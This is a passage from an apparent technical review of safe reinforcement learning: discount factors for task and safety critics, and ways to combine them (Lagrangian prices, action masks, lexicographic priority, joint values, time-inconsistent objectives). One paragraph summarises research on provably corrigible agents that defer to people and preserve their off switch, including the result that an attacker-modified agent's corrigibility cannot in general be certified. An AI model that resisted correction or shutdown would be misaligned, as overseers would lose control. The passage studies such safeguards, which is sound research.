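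Lower variance doesn't seem to fully explain why discounts below 1 work better. PPO's critic normally trains on the whole recorded return, which includes the noise from every later step, so Zhang and colleagues switched it to one-step targets, which contain much less of this noise. At a discount of 1, this improved performance in four of the six tasks, but discounts below 1 were still better.

They then reduced the noise further by resetting the simulator at each state, trying up to four extra actions and averaging the resulting targets. This should help, or at least do no harm, if the critic's estimates at the extra states are reasonably accurate. That roughly held at a discount of 0.99, but at a discount of 1 the extra samples caused a significant drop in performance in four of the six tasks. The critic had never trained on the extra states, so the drop suggests that it generalised worse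 with a discount of 1.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the difficulty lies in representation. The lower layers of a critic turn the raw state into features, and the last layer combines the features into a value. Good features may be harder to find for a long horizon. To test this, they replaced the discounted value with the expected plain sum of rewards over the next $H$ steps. The critic learns a value for every horizon up to $H$, each from the one before:

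$$v^{i}(s) \leftarrow r + v^{i-1}(s'), \qquad v^0 = 0$$

The update has no discount, so changing $H$ alters the horizon without scaling down the noise from the next state's estimate. The critic had one output head per horizon, and the heads shared features. The best $H$ was usually below the maximum of 1,024 when the network had only the heads up to $H$. But when the network had all 1,024 heads and the agent used head $H$, 1,024 was almost always among the best choices. A short horizon therefore helped only when the network didn't also have to learn the long ones, which is good evidence that features matter as well as noise.

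A small calculation supports the same explanation. Zhang and colleagues described each state in a 100-state chain with 30 random features, and many states were nearly indistinguishable. They computed the true values and the best possible fit exactly, so there was no sampling noise. The average relative error still grew with the discount factor.

They don't claim that longer horizons are always harder, and some safety critics may well be exceptions. For example, if every step has the same small chance of failure, a single constant can represent the discounted risk at any discount factor. If the only danger is one cliff on a plain, a low discount factor produces a sharp local peak in risk, which may be harder to fit than the gentler slope at a high one.

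### Many horizons at once

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* trains one network to predict the same reward at many discounts, the opposite of using a short horizon. Each discount has its own small output layer on shared features. A weighted sum of the values approximates hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $t$ steps away has weight $1/(1+kt)$. This weight falls quickly at first and slowly later, as human impatience often does.

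The agent beat Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN, on 14 of 19 Atari games with three seeds each. But an agent that learned all the horizons and acted on only one did nearly as well. The gain therefore seems to come from learning the extra predictions, which probably improves the shared features, rather than from using hyperbolic discounting to choose actions.

Prioritised replay, which trains more often on experiences with large prediction errors, usually helps Rainbow, but it made the multi-horizon agent worse on four of ten games. The priority was the average error across all discounts. A task critic and a safety critic that share a replay memory could have a similar problem, because a rare near-miss with a large safety error may get a low priority if its task error is small.

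Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, criticise the way the hyperbolic agent combines its values. Suppose it gives equal weight to discounts of 0.9 and 0.99 at the start. By step 20, the part of the original objective with discount 0.9 has shrunk to 12% of its starting weight and the other part to 82%. To follow the original plan, the agent should now weight the two values at 13% and 87%. With fixed weights, it still uses 50% and 50%, as if the episode had just begun. The corrected weights are

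$$w_{i,t} = \frac{w_i\gamma_i^t}{\sum_j w_j\gamma_j^t}$$

Moghimi and colleagues gave their agent these weights and the current step number. It beat the fixed-weight version on 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18%. When the fixed-weight version also received the step number, the agent beat it on 33 games, with a median improvement of 8%, so part of the original gain came from the step number.

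This criticism concerns how the agent acts and doesn't count against learning several horizons. Moghimi and colleagues also found some support for the benefit of doing so. An agent that learned ten horizons and acted only on the longest beat an ordinary agent with a discount of 0.99 on 30 of 50 games, by a median of 9.6%. However, its longest discount was close to 0.999, so it also acted on a much longer horizon than the ordinary agent, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Learning ten horizons added less than 5% to the training time.

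*Multi-timescale Reinforcement Learning by Value Reconstruction* adds a network that reconstructs the sequence of rewards from values at several discounts, along with weights that change with what the agent observes. The method significantly outperformed earlier ones on simulated control tasks and in the CARLA driving simulator. Like the Atari results, these results concern task reward.

### Sharing a network

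*Agent57* (2020), another Atari agent with a novelty bonus, uses entirely separate networks for the values of score and novelty. In a small test grid, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a coin, while the best way to collect the novelty bonus was to avoid the coin and visit every other square. As the weight on novelty rose, a single network had to represent very different values. Separate networks made the agent much less sensitive to that weight. On Atari, removing the separation reduced performance by more than 20%.

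*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) explains the design by noting that training one value can interfere with the other, particularly when the novelty bonus is poorly aligned with the score. Task rewards and safety costs often conflict too, so shared safety critics may suffer similar interference, though the paper doesn't test them.

Zhang and colleagues have more encouraging evidence, from policies that share a network. In theory, when the objective is discounted, a policy update from step $t$ should have weight $\gamma^t$, but most software omits it. PPO scored better on the discounted objective without this weight in 8 of 12 settings. They then restored the weight for the acting policy and added a second policy head, which learned mostly from late steps and could affect behaviour only through shared layers. The agent with the second head did better than the correctly weighted agent without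 it in all eight settings and roughly matched ordinary PPO in five.

They also flipped the sign of the rewards late in each episode, which reversed the training signal from those steps. Ordinary PPO did much worse than the correctly weighted agent in 10 of the 12 settings, but the agent with the extra head did about as well as the correctly weighted one. The conflicting signal in the shared layers did little harm there, presumably because the network had enough capacity for both signals.

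*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) shares features between a reward critic and a safety critic so that the features carry information about both reward and safety. A Lagrange multiplier controls how much the safety critic's accuracy counts in the joint training loss. If that multiplier fell to zero, training would presumably stop adding safety information to the shared features.

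The 1,024-head experiment suggests another drawback of sharing features. If the task critic has a short horizon and the safety critic a long one, the shared features must serve both, and the task critic may lose much of the benefit of its short horizon. Separate networks would avoid this but require more computation.

### Evidence from safety critics

*Recovery RL* (2020) compares safety critics at several discounts in simulated navigation tasks. A higher discount made the estimated risk rise more gradually towards obstacles, which allows an earlier warning. When the discount was too high, large risk estimates spread so widely that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. Some of these large estimates may be accurate rather than learning errors. If the policy would eventually hit an obstacle from almost anywhere, the exact risk at a discount near 1 is close to 1 almost everywhere.

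In Simsir and colleagues' test, a higher safety discount made the agent more cautious, but this result has the same ambiguity because the discount also changes the size of the penalty. The λ-Reachability experiments on humanoid robots come closer to testing learning because they scored every critic against the same recorded dangers. Critics with longer look-aheads mostly scored better. But λ in those experiments does not discount a sum of costs. A fair test for such a sum would keep the safety score fixed and change only the critic's horizon, as Zhang and colleagues' test did for reward.

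Guarantees also exist for limits on the average cost per step, which need no discount. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) proves an upper bound on how far a policy can exceed such a limit after a training update.

Learning the same safety cost at two discounts could be useful even if neither is easier to learn. The 4.8% chance of an immediate crash and the certain crash 30 steps away score about the same at a discount of 0.9, but at 0.99 they score 0.048 and 0.74. Comparing two safety critics could therefore distinguish an unlikely crash from a distant one.

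## How are two value functions turned into one choice of action?

A task critic and a safety critic give an agent two numbers for every action, but the agent can take only one action. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a narrow ledge, use a ramp or make a long detour, and its critics estimate the following:

| Action | Task value | Discounted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 10 | 0.20 |
| Ramp | 8 | 0.04 |
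| Detour | 5 | 0.01 |

The robot can penalize risk, forbid actions that are too risky, put safety strictly before task reward, or learn one value that combines both objectives. These rules can lead to different choices from the same estimates.

### A price on risk

With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the robot takes the action that maximizes task value minus $\lambda$ times risk. It chooses the ledge if $\lambda$ is below 12.5, the ramp if $\lambda$ is between 12.5 and 100, and the detour if $\lambda$ is above 100.

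Training finds the price by repeating one update. If $\hat\rho$ is the average risk in the latest round of training, $d$ is the limit and $\eta$ is a step size, then

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat\rho - d)\big)$$

With a risk limit of 0.05, a step size of 20 and a starting risk weight of 0, the robot begins with the ledge. The ledge's risk is 0.15 over the limit, so the weight rises by 3 per round. After five rounds the weight is 15, and the robot switches to the ramp. The ramp's risk is 0.01 under the limit, so the weight falls by 0.2 per round. Thirteen rounds later it drops below 12.5 and the robot goes back to the ledge.

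This cycle never ends, and a smaller step size only makes the swings narrower. In the long run, the robot takes the ledge about once in 16 rounds, for an average risk of exactly 0.05 and an average task value of 8.125. That beats the ramp's 8, so crossing the ledge occasionally is correct under the problem as stated. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that a constrained problem may have no best policy that always takes the same action in the same state, so the search has to include policies that choose at random.

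If some policy satisfies the limit with room to spare, and the penalty weight changes slowly enough for the learned policy to keep up, the learned policy is therefore guaranteed to end up within the limit on average. This guarantee doesn't rule out a 20% risk on one run in sixteen, and it doesn't cover the five rounds the agent spent on the ledge while the penalty weight was still too low.

Unequal discounts don't affect the price update, which only compares a measured cost with a limit. They do affect the policy update. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) combines the two critics into $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$ and proves that an ordinary policy update then improves the priced objective, but the proof relies on reward and cost having the same discount. With two discounts, the update for the action at step $t$ should be

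$$\big(\gamma^t Q_r - \lambda\,\gamma_c^t\, Q_c\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t|s_t)$$

where the last factor is the change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ that makes the action more likely. If the safety discount is the lower of the two, the price of risk falls relative to reward as the run goes on. Most software omits these powers and charges the full price at every step. A safety engineer would probably prefer that, since a ledge is just as dangerous at step 50 as at step 0. But the agent is then no longer optimising the objective in the theorem, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

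### Keeping count of the cost so far

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, keep the price but change what it applies to. If $C$ is the total cost of a run and $b$ is the budget, their constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; C - b)\big] \le 0$$

With a budget of 25, a run that costs 10 can no longer make up for a run that costs 40. The method works as follows:

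1. A counter starts at $-b$, and the agent adds each cost to it in full, without discounting. The policy and both critics receive the counter as an input.
2. Separate critics for reward and cost predict a range of possible future totals instead of a single average.
3. The agent adds the counter to each predicted future cost and averages only the amounts above zero. The result is the expected overspend.
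4. The policy maximises the task value minus $\lambda$ times the expected overspend.
5. After complete runs, $\lambda$ rises if the average overspend was more than a tiny tolerance and falls if it was less.

The tolerance in step 5 is only one millionth, but without it the penalty weight could rise and never fall, because the amount over budget is never negative. In a task where a simulated car drives to goals among hazards with a budget of zero, the agent earned a reward of 13.3 without the tolerance and 26.2 with it.

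Training draws the starting budget at random between 0 and 30 and learns a separate price for each of 31 budgets. A designer can then change the budget without training again. These are the results for the car task with a budget of 25:

| Agent | Return | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Same, but with a limit on average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
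| Ordinary multiplier, no counter | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

The full method gets about 9% less return than the ordinary agent and goes over budget about a third as often. It also gets higher returns than every outside comparison method on all 16 navigation tasks in the benchmark. That comparison is less controlled, because the outside methods lacked some of the full method's general improvements, such as learning from ten steps of reward at a time.

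Moghimi and Ávila Pires use one discount for reward and cost, 0.999 in the navigation tasks, though they say their formulation could allow one per signal. The counter adds up past costs at full weight, while the critic discounts future ones. For a policy that costs 0.025 at each of 1,000 steps, the forecast at the start is 15.8 instead of 25, so the agent appears to have about nine more units of budget than it does. The error shrinks during the run as real costs replace forecasts. A discounted counter, which would match the forecast, performed substantially worse. They list the lack of a theoretical analysis of the undiscounted version as a limitation.

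### An action mask

An action mask with a threshold of 0.05 removes the ledge, so the robot takes the ramp, the better of the two remaining actions. Unlike the penalty, the mask never lets the robot cross the ledge occasionally and offset the risk with many safe runs. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 leaves only the detour, and at 0.005 no actions remain, so the designer has to supply a fallback.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) presents an early version for deep reinforcement learning called SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). The robot is meant to learn about danger where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator, and then use that knowledge while learning a riskier task. The only safety information is a label that is 1 if the robot has fallen or dropped its object and 0 otherwise, and failure ends the episode. Like the first-hit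 critic of Simsir and colleagues, the safety critic $Q_{\text{safe}}$ estimates a discounted risk of first failure, with its own discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$.

That discount was very low, at 0.7 by default and 0.65 in one task, and the default threshold was 0.1. At 0.7, a failure that is certain to happen in six steps scores 0.118, so the mask blocks the action, but one seven steps away scores 0.082, so the mask allows it. Six steps of warning may be enough for a legged robot that can catch itself within a few steps, but not for a heavy vehicle that needs fifty steps to stop.

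The critic also needs to know how the robot will behave after the action. Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that ordinary training data give a misleading answer, because they include runs by early, almost random policies. A careful step followed by reckless ones looks dangerous, so the critic becomes too pessimistic. They therefore train the critic on runs in which the mask is already active:

1. In the pre-training task, the policy learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards varied behaviour as well as success. This exposes the robot to many situations.
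2. At intervals, the masked policy runs for a few episodes and the critic learns from them. The robot favours actions with a risk just under the threshold, to find out where the boundary really lies.
3. In the new task, the robot samples several actions from its policy at each step, discards those above the threshold and chooses among the rest. If none is left, it takes the one with the lowest risk.
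4. A Lagrange multiplier also penalises the policy for proposing risky actions, so SQRL combines a mask with a price.

As a practical compromise on the main idea, the critic's training target takes the next action from the unmasked policy, because the critic wrongly rejects most actions at the start of training.

SQRL was tested in three simulated domains. In a navigation task called drunk spider, the agent can cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or walk round them. It fell into the lava about 1% of the time while learning. It walked round when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2. In the second domain, a four-legged robot that had learned to move at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4. With SQRL it fell around 5% of the time during learning, and with ordinary SAC and the same pre-training it fell about three times as often. In the last domain, a robot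 hand had to turn a cube further than it had in pre-training. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but ordinary SAC did the task better, probably because SQRL's mask ruled out too many actions.

The theory promises more than these results can confirm. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the new task keeps its discounted risk below the threshold, on four assumptions:

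- The critic is exact.
- An action that can lead straight to failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
- Pre-training covered everything the robot meets later.
- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

They don't make these assumptions in their experiments.

Even in theory, the critic has to be trained on the policy it constrains. Suppose one action has a 12% chance of immediate failure and the pre-trained policy is otherwise perfectly safe. The action scores $0.7 \times 0.12 = 0.084$, so the mask allows it. If the new task rewards this action and the policy learns to take it at every step, the true discounted risk is 0.22, and the robot fails after about eight steps on average. The critic's score reflects this higher risk only if the critic is retrained on the new policy, a step that the published fine-tuning algorithm doesn't list. Even with retraining,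 the problem can recur. The updated critic forbids the action, which makes the policy safe again, so at the next retraining the action's score returns to 0.084 and the mask allows it again.

A mask uses risk only to allow or forbid actions, and task value only to rank the allowed ones. Because it never adds the two, each critic can have any discount factor. However, the meaning of a given risk threshold depends on the safety discount.

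### A fixed order of priority

A robot that puts safety strictly first takes the action with the lowest risk and uses task value only to break ties. It would choose the detour even if the ledge had a task value of a million. This ordering is called lexicographic, after dictionary order, in which the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters match. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give learning algorithms for any number of ranked rewards, prove that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies, and use them to impose safety constraints.

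With exact values, strict priority works for any pair of discount factors. The safety values determine the lowest-risk actions in each state, and any policy that takes only those actions minimizes discounted risk. Choosing among these actions to maximize task reward is then an ordinary decision problem with fewer actions and its own discount factor.

But the safety discount now matters much more, because no task value can outweigh a difference in safety value. At a discount of 0.9, a certain crash 50 steps away counts as a risk of 0.005, and a 1% chance of a crash on the next step counts as a risk of 0.009. A strictly safety-first robot would choose the certain crash, however bad that was for its task.

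Learned values also rarely tie exactly, so a practical version needs a tolerance. If the robot treats risks within 0.05 of the lowest as equal, the ramp and the detour tie and it takes the ramp. But the robot can use up the tolerance at every step, so a tolerance of $\tau$ can add as much as $\tau/(1-\gamma_c)$ to the discounted risk. For a tolerance of 0.001, that limit is 0.01 at a safety discount of 0.9 and 0.1 at 0.99. At 0.999 it is 1, which gives no protection.

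Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies fixed priority to corrigibility, meaning that an agent accepts correction and shutdown. The agent has five separate utility functions:

- deference to people
- preserving access to its off switch
- truthfulness
- low impact, measured by an extension of attainable utility preservation
- a bounded task reward

Nayebi adds up the utilities with weights far enough apart to enforce their order of priority. He proves that the agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of an off-switch game in which the players have incomplete information. For agents that act over many steps and can copy themselves, he bounds the probability of breaking any of the safety properties, even if their learned utilities and their planning are imperfect. He also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent modified by an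 attacker will ever stop being corrigible, although it is possible to certify safety over a limited number of steps.

A weighted sum is more sensitive to discounts than a true lexicographic rule, because the safety weight has to outweigh the largest possible task value. If task rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the task discount is 0.99, that value can reach 100. For a violation 200 steps away to outweigh it, the safety weight must be about 750 if the safety discount is also 0.99, and about 140 billion if the safety discount is 0.9. Numbers that large would leave a neural network with almost no precision for the task. A hierarchy built from discounted values would therefore work better if higher priorities had longer horizons.

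### One joint value function

Rao and colleagues combine the objectives inside the value function. The safety value caps the task value, so a high return counts only if the agent is also safe enough.

Their safety value is a worst-case margin, not a risk. As a rough stand-in for the delivery robot, take 0.05 minus each action's risk, which gives −0.15 for the ledge, 0.01 for the ramp and 0.04 for the detour. A scale $K$ converts safety into units of task value, and the joint value is the smaller of the task value and $K$ times the safety value:

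| $K$ | Ledge | Ramp | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −15 | 1 | 4 | Detour |
| 400 | −60 | 4 | 5 | Detour |
| 1,000 | −150 | 8 | 5 | Ramp |

The ledge has a negative value at every scale. A small $K$ also keeps the value of the barely safe ramp low, so the robot is more cautious than necessary.

In the full method the ceiling applies at every step. Without the adversary that Rao and colleagues include, and with $K$ already built into the margin $g$ and the safety value $Y$, the equation is

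$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r,\, g\} + \gamma\min\big\{r + \mathbb{E}[V(s')],\; Y(s,a)\big\}$$

where $V(s')$ is the best joint value available at the next state. If neither ceiling applies, this reduces to the ordinary $r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. The safety value $Y$ comes from the discounted safety Bellman equation and describes the joint policy itself, so each value depends on the other. A small change in $Q$ can switch the preferred action and make $Y$ jump. Rao and colleagues therefore learn $Y$ with much larger steps than $Q$, so that $Y$ has nearly settled for the current policy before that policy changes much.

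For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that learning converges to the best task return available to any policy that stays safe. The scale has to be at least

$$K^* = \frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\delta$ is the smallest safety value that safe policies reach. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 10,000. If safe policies can come arbitrarily close to the boundary, no finite scale is enough, though under a further condition the loss shrinks as $K$ grows.

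The theorem also assumes that learning ends up close to a safe solution and that the safety value is clearly negative for every action that could lead out of the safe set. The second assumption is strong, because discounting can make the safety value positive even in a state where failure is unavoidable. The theorem applies to the policy that training produces, not to the robot's safety during training.

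An experiment small enough for exact calculation allows a direct comparison with masks. An object moves along a line and has to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest at 1.2, outside the limit. The problem has 60,379 states and nine actions. Every method in the table avoided all violations, so they differ only in how much task value they lost compared with the best safe policy:

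| Method | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mask with separately computed critics | 0.301 | 0.507 |
| Filter that switches to the safest action when needed | 0.452 | 0.820 |
| Joint value, $K$ = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint value, $K$ = 10,000 | 0.541 | 3.039 |
| Joint value, $K$ = 1,000 | 5.615 | 11.204 |

The reward is at most 1 per step, so the mask lost on average less than a third of the maximum reward for a single step. Rao and colleagues accept that this simple combination is already near-optimal. The joint value beat it only at the largest scale.

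The mask's small loss arises because its task critic learned without the mask, so it ranks actions by how well they prepare for a move past the limit that the mask will never allow. The comparison's reference solution avoids this by running ordinary value iteration over only the allowed actions. A designer who has a good mask can get the same benefit by training the task critic with the mask on, which requires no scale $K$.

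For larger problems, Rao and colleagues built a neural version called JointSAC and tested it on 11 simulated robot tasks in which an adversary pushes the robot. Its average cost per episode was never above 0.03. On one hopping task it earned a reward of 3,267, compared with 1,170 for a safety filter that had no violations. Some methods with a Lagrange multiplier earned more reward but were less safe. On a walking task, PPO with a multiplier earned 3,963 with an average cost of 0.25, while JointSAC earned 2,870 with an average cost of 0. These are good results, but the experimenters chose $K$ separately for each kind of robot, using the largest value that caused no violations or instability, which ranged from 200 to 1,200. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks.

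The theory uses one discount for both objectives, partly because a single episode can't have two different chances of continuing. In the neural experiments, though, the safety discount rises from 0.85 to the task's 0.99 during training, so the two are unequal until the end. With unequal discounts, each update would still converge separately, but the paper has no proof that they converge together.

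A simpler way to get a single value is to change the reward. Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, use SQRL's critic with its own discount factor. They multiply a positive reward by $1-\lambda Q_{\text{safe}}$, multiply a negative reward by $\lambda Q_{\text{safe}}$, and add a large penalty for failure. The weight on the critic, $\lambda$, is not adjusted towards a limit during training. Their safety proof allows unequal discount factors, and its condition contains the ratio $\gamma/\gamma_{\text{safe}}$. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that violations are deterministic, and that an agent that can no longer avoid failure will fail within a fixed number of steps, which they set to 10.

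The condition holds automatically if $\lambda$ is at most $1/\gamma_{\text{safe}}$, because the failure penalty is then large enough to make any unsafe run worse than any safe one. The guarantee therefore comes from the penalty, and the critic mainly provides earlier warnings during learning. These warnings distort the task, since a negative reward almost disappears when the risk is near zero, so a robot that wastes energy safely is barely penalized for it. In seven simulated tasks, the method had fewer violations than most of its six competitors, with similar or better returns. One competitor, SQRL, had to run without the pre-training it was designed to use.

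*Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) multiplies the reward by a weight that depends on the expected total cost, which is the undiscounted cost so far plus the critic's discounted forecast of future cost. Reward and cost share one discount factor. In the paper's example with a cost limit of 25, the weight is almost 1 at an expected total of 20, about 0.67 at 24, zero at 25 and −8 at 27. This discourages exceeding the limit as long as task rewards are positive. But if the reward for a mistake is −1, an agent with an expected total of 27 would receive +8 for making it.

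## Can one fixed policy be best under two discounts?

Usually no fixed policy is best under two different discounts. If an agent maximises task value minus a multiplier times safety cost, the best action in a state generally depends on how many steps have passed. In a plan made at the start, the weight of safety cost relative to task reward changes by a factor of $\gamma_c/\gamma$ at every step, so with discounts of 0.99 for the task and 0.999 for safety, it doubles about every 77 steps. The table gives this weight as a multiple of its starting value.

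| Task discount | Safety discount | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 23,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 1.09 | 2.5 | 8,500 |
| 0.9967 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.008 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.00007 | practically 0 |

Suppose the delivery robot repeatedly chooses between the same routes, with the same estimates each time. It takes the ledge when the weight on risk is below 12.5, the ramp when it is between 12.5 and 100, and the detour when it is above 100. If the weight starts at 10 and the safety discount is 0.999, the robot initially plans to take the ledge up to step 24, the ramp from step 25 and the detour from step 255. If the weight starts at 150 and the safety discount is 0.9, it plans to take the detour at first, the ramp from step 5 and the ledge from step 27.

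A robot that resets the safety weight to its full value in every state before adding its two critics follows neither plan. In the first case, where safety has the longer horizon, it takes the ledge every time and keeps postponing the caution it planned. In the second, where safety has the shorter horizon, it takes the detour every time, which makes it safer than its plan.

### Putting off work for ever

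Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example small enough to work out by hand. At every step, an agent either plays or works, and neither choice affects what it can do later. Playing earns 0.5, with a discount of 0.5. Working earns 0.3, with a discount of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted sums:

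| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

At the first step, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Discounted to the start, play at the second step is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and work is worth $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, so work is better from then on. The best plan is to play once and then always work.

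The agent therefore plays today and plans to start working tomorrow. But tomorrow it compares 0.5 with 0.3 again and plays again, so it never works, which is the worst plan in the table.

The same thing can happen with maintenance. Suppose a controller can either run a machine at full speed this week or service it. Output counts mainly in the week it is produced, while the damage that servicing prevents counts for much longer. With Pitis's numbers, the best plan every week is to run the machine now and start servicing it next week, so the controller never services it. Safety has the longer horizon here, which a designer may well have chosen out of caution.

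More accurate critics wouldn't help. Suppose the agent starts with a policy of always working, worth 3.00. Its critics correctly estimate that playing now and working afterwards would be worth 3.20, so the agent switches to playing. But the agent has only one state, so a stationary policy that plays now must also play at every later step, and its value falls to 1.00. With a single discount, this kind of update can never make a policy worse. The failure here is related to the oscillation that Geibel and Wysotzki warned about. Foresight wouldn't help either, because an agent that knows it will play tomorrow still does better by playing today.

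A policy update with the correct powers of each discount avoids the trap. It compares the totals over the whole run, 1.00 for play and 3.00 for work, and so moves towards always working, the best stationary policy. Without these powers, which most software omits, the agent again compares 0.5 with 0.3 and never works.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines a discount function as temporally consistent if an agent that prefers one stream of rewards to another still prefers it when both streams start $n$ steps later. Exponential discounting by $\gamma^t$ is consistent, but every other discount function can produce preferences that change over time. A sum of two exponential discounts with different rates is not exponential, so an agent that combines two consistent objectives can be inconsistent. *Markov Decision Processes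 with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) also discusses weighted sums of two discounted values alongside work on dynamic inconsistency, much of it prompted by experiments on human choices.

### What the best policy looks like

Operations researchers had worked out the structure of the best policy long before. In *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz (1994) studied sums of discounted rewards in which each reward has its own discount factor. They showed that even with finitely many states and actions, there may be no stationary policy, deterministic or randomized, that is close to optimal. In Pitis's example, for instance, a policy that works with probability $q$ at every step is worth $1 + 2q$, which is at most 3.00, while the best plan is worth 3.20.

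They also proved that every such finite problem has an optimal policy that is deterministic, depends only on the current state and the step number, and is stationary from some step onward. Playing once and then always working is one such policy.

Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, explain the first part of the result. If the state includes the step number $t$, the two-discount problem becomes an ordinary one. When safety has the larger discount, the new problem has the discount $\gamma_c$ and the reward

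$$\Big(\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_c}\Big)^{t} r_t - \lambda c_t$$

Every ordinary discounted problem of this kind has an optimal stationary policy, but a policy that is stationary in the enlarged problem can still depend on time in the original one.

The reason the policy eventually settles is that the objective with the largest discount factor takes over. Divide everything the agent can still gain or lose from step $n$ onward by $\gamma_c^n$. The safety part keeps its size, while the task part shrinks by the factor $(\gamma/\gamma_c)^n$. Now let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest loss in priced safety value that a single wrong action can cause, and let $D$ be the largest difference that the agent's behaviour can make to its task value. Once

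$$\Big(\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_c}\Big)^{n} D < \varepsilon$$

no task gain can make up for even the smallest safety mistake. From that step on, an optimal policy takes only actions that are optimal for safety, and uses task value to choose among them if there are several. The late phase is therefore a strict order of priority, with the longest horizon first. The algorithm finds this late policy and then works backwards from the switch to find the best action at each earlier step.

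In Pitis's example, work has the larger discount, $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, $D$ is 1 and the ratio of the discounts is 0.56. The condition holds from step 3, counting the first step as 0. The best plan switches at step 1, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the switching time. With discounts of 0.99 for the task and 0.999 for safety, $D = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that limit is step 1,018.

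If safety has the smaller discount, the task eventually dominates instead. Suppose the discounts are 0.99 for the task and 0.9 for safety, the agent's behaviour can change its weighted safety value by up to 10, and the smallest task mistake lowers task value by 0.01. From step 73 at the latest, the optimal plan uses safety only to break ties between equally good task actions. A robot that is careful for its first 73 steps and then almost indifferent to crashes is not what any engineer would want. A designer who gives safety the shorter horizon is therefore relying on the agent not to optimise its stated objective exactly.

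The switch can also come very late. *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) considers a problem in which two policies tie exactly under the largest discount. A tiny change to that discount usually breaks the tie, so the algorithm can choose between them without a second objective. But $\varepsilon$ is then tiny too, and the upper limit on the switching time grows towards infinity as the change shrinks.

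Some ways of discounting also have no optimal policy that eventually becomes stationary. Carmon and Shwartz describe an agent at a junction that can take a two-step loop for a reward of 3 or a four-step loop for a reward of 4. Rewards are discounted as usual, but those at every sixth step count double. Carmon calculates that, at a discount of 0.45, always taking the short loop is worth 6.79, always taking the long one 8.17, and alternating between them 8.19. No eventually stationary policy is optimal for this problem, even though the weight of a reward falls at every step.

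### With a limit on safety cost

The results so far assume a fixed weight on risk. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995), also by Feinberg and Shwartz, covers problems with constraints instead, where the objective and each constraint can have different discounts. If any policy satisfies the constraints, there is an optimal one that is stationary and deterministic from some step onward. Before that step, it may depend on time and choose actions at random, but the number of extra actions it needs to randomize is at most the number of constraints.

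With one safety limit, the agent therefore needs to choose at random in at most one combination of state and step, and between only two actions. A stationary policy that mixes the ledge and the ramp would have to choose between them at random on every delivery. This limit on randomness was a new result even for problems with a single discount, and it could make a constrained policy easier to inspect, since all of its randomness is in one place.

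*Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999) treats the simplest case, in which an agent minimises one discounted cost subject to a limit on another with a different discount. This is the task-and-safety problem with a single safety signal. The paper gives an algorithm for computing an optimal policy. However, the limit applies to the total safety cost discounted from the start, so if the safety horizon is short, the agent can meet the limit by being careful only early on.

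*Mixed Criteria*, a survey of this field by Feinberg and Shwartz, gives examples of how unequal discounts arise in practice. Computing costs may fall at one exponential rate while the value of money falls at another, and systems with several unreliable components in parallel also lead to several discounts. Feinberg and Shwartz warn that the usual interpretation of a discount as a random lifetime doesn't extend to problems with mixed discounts, because these can't in general be understood as problems with several time scales.

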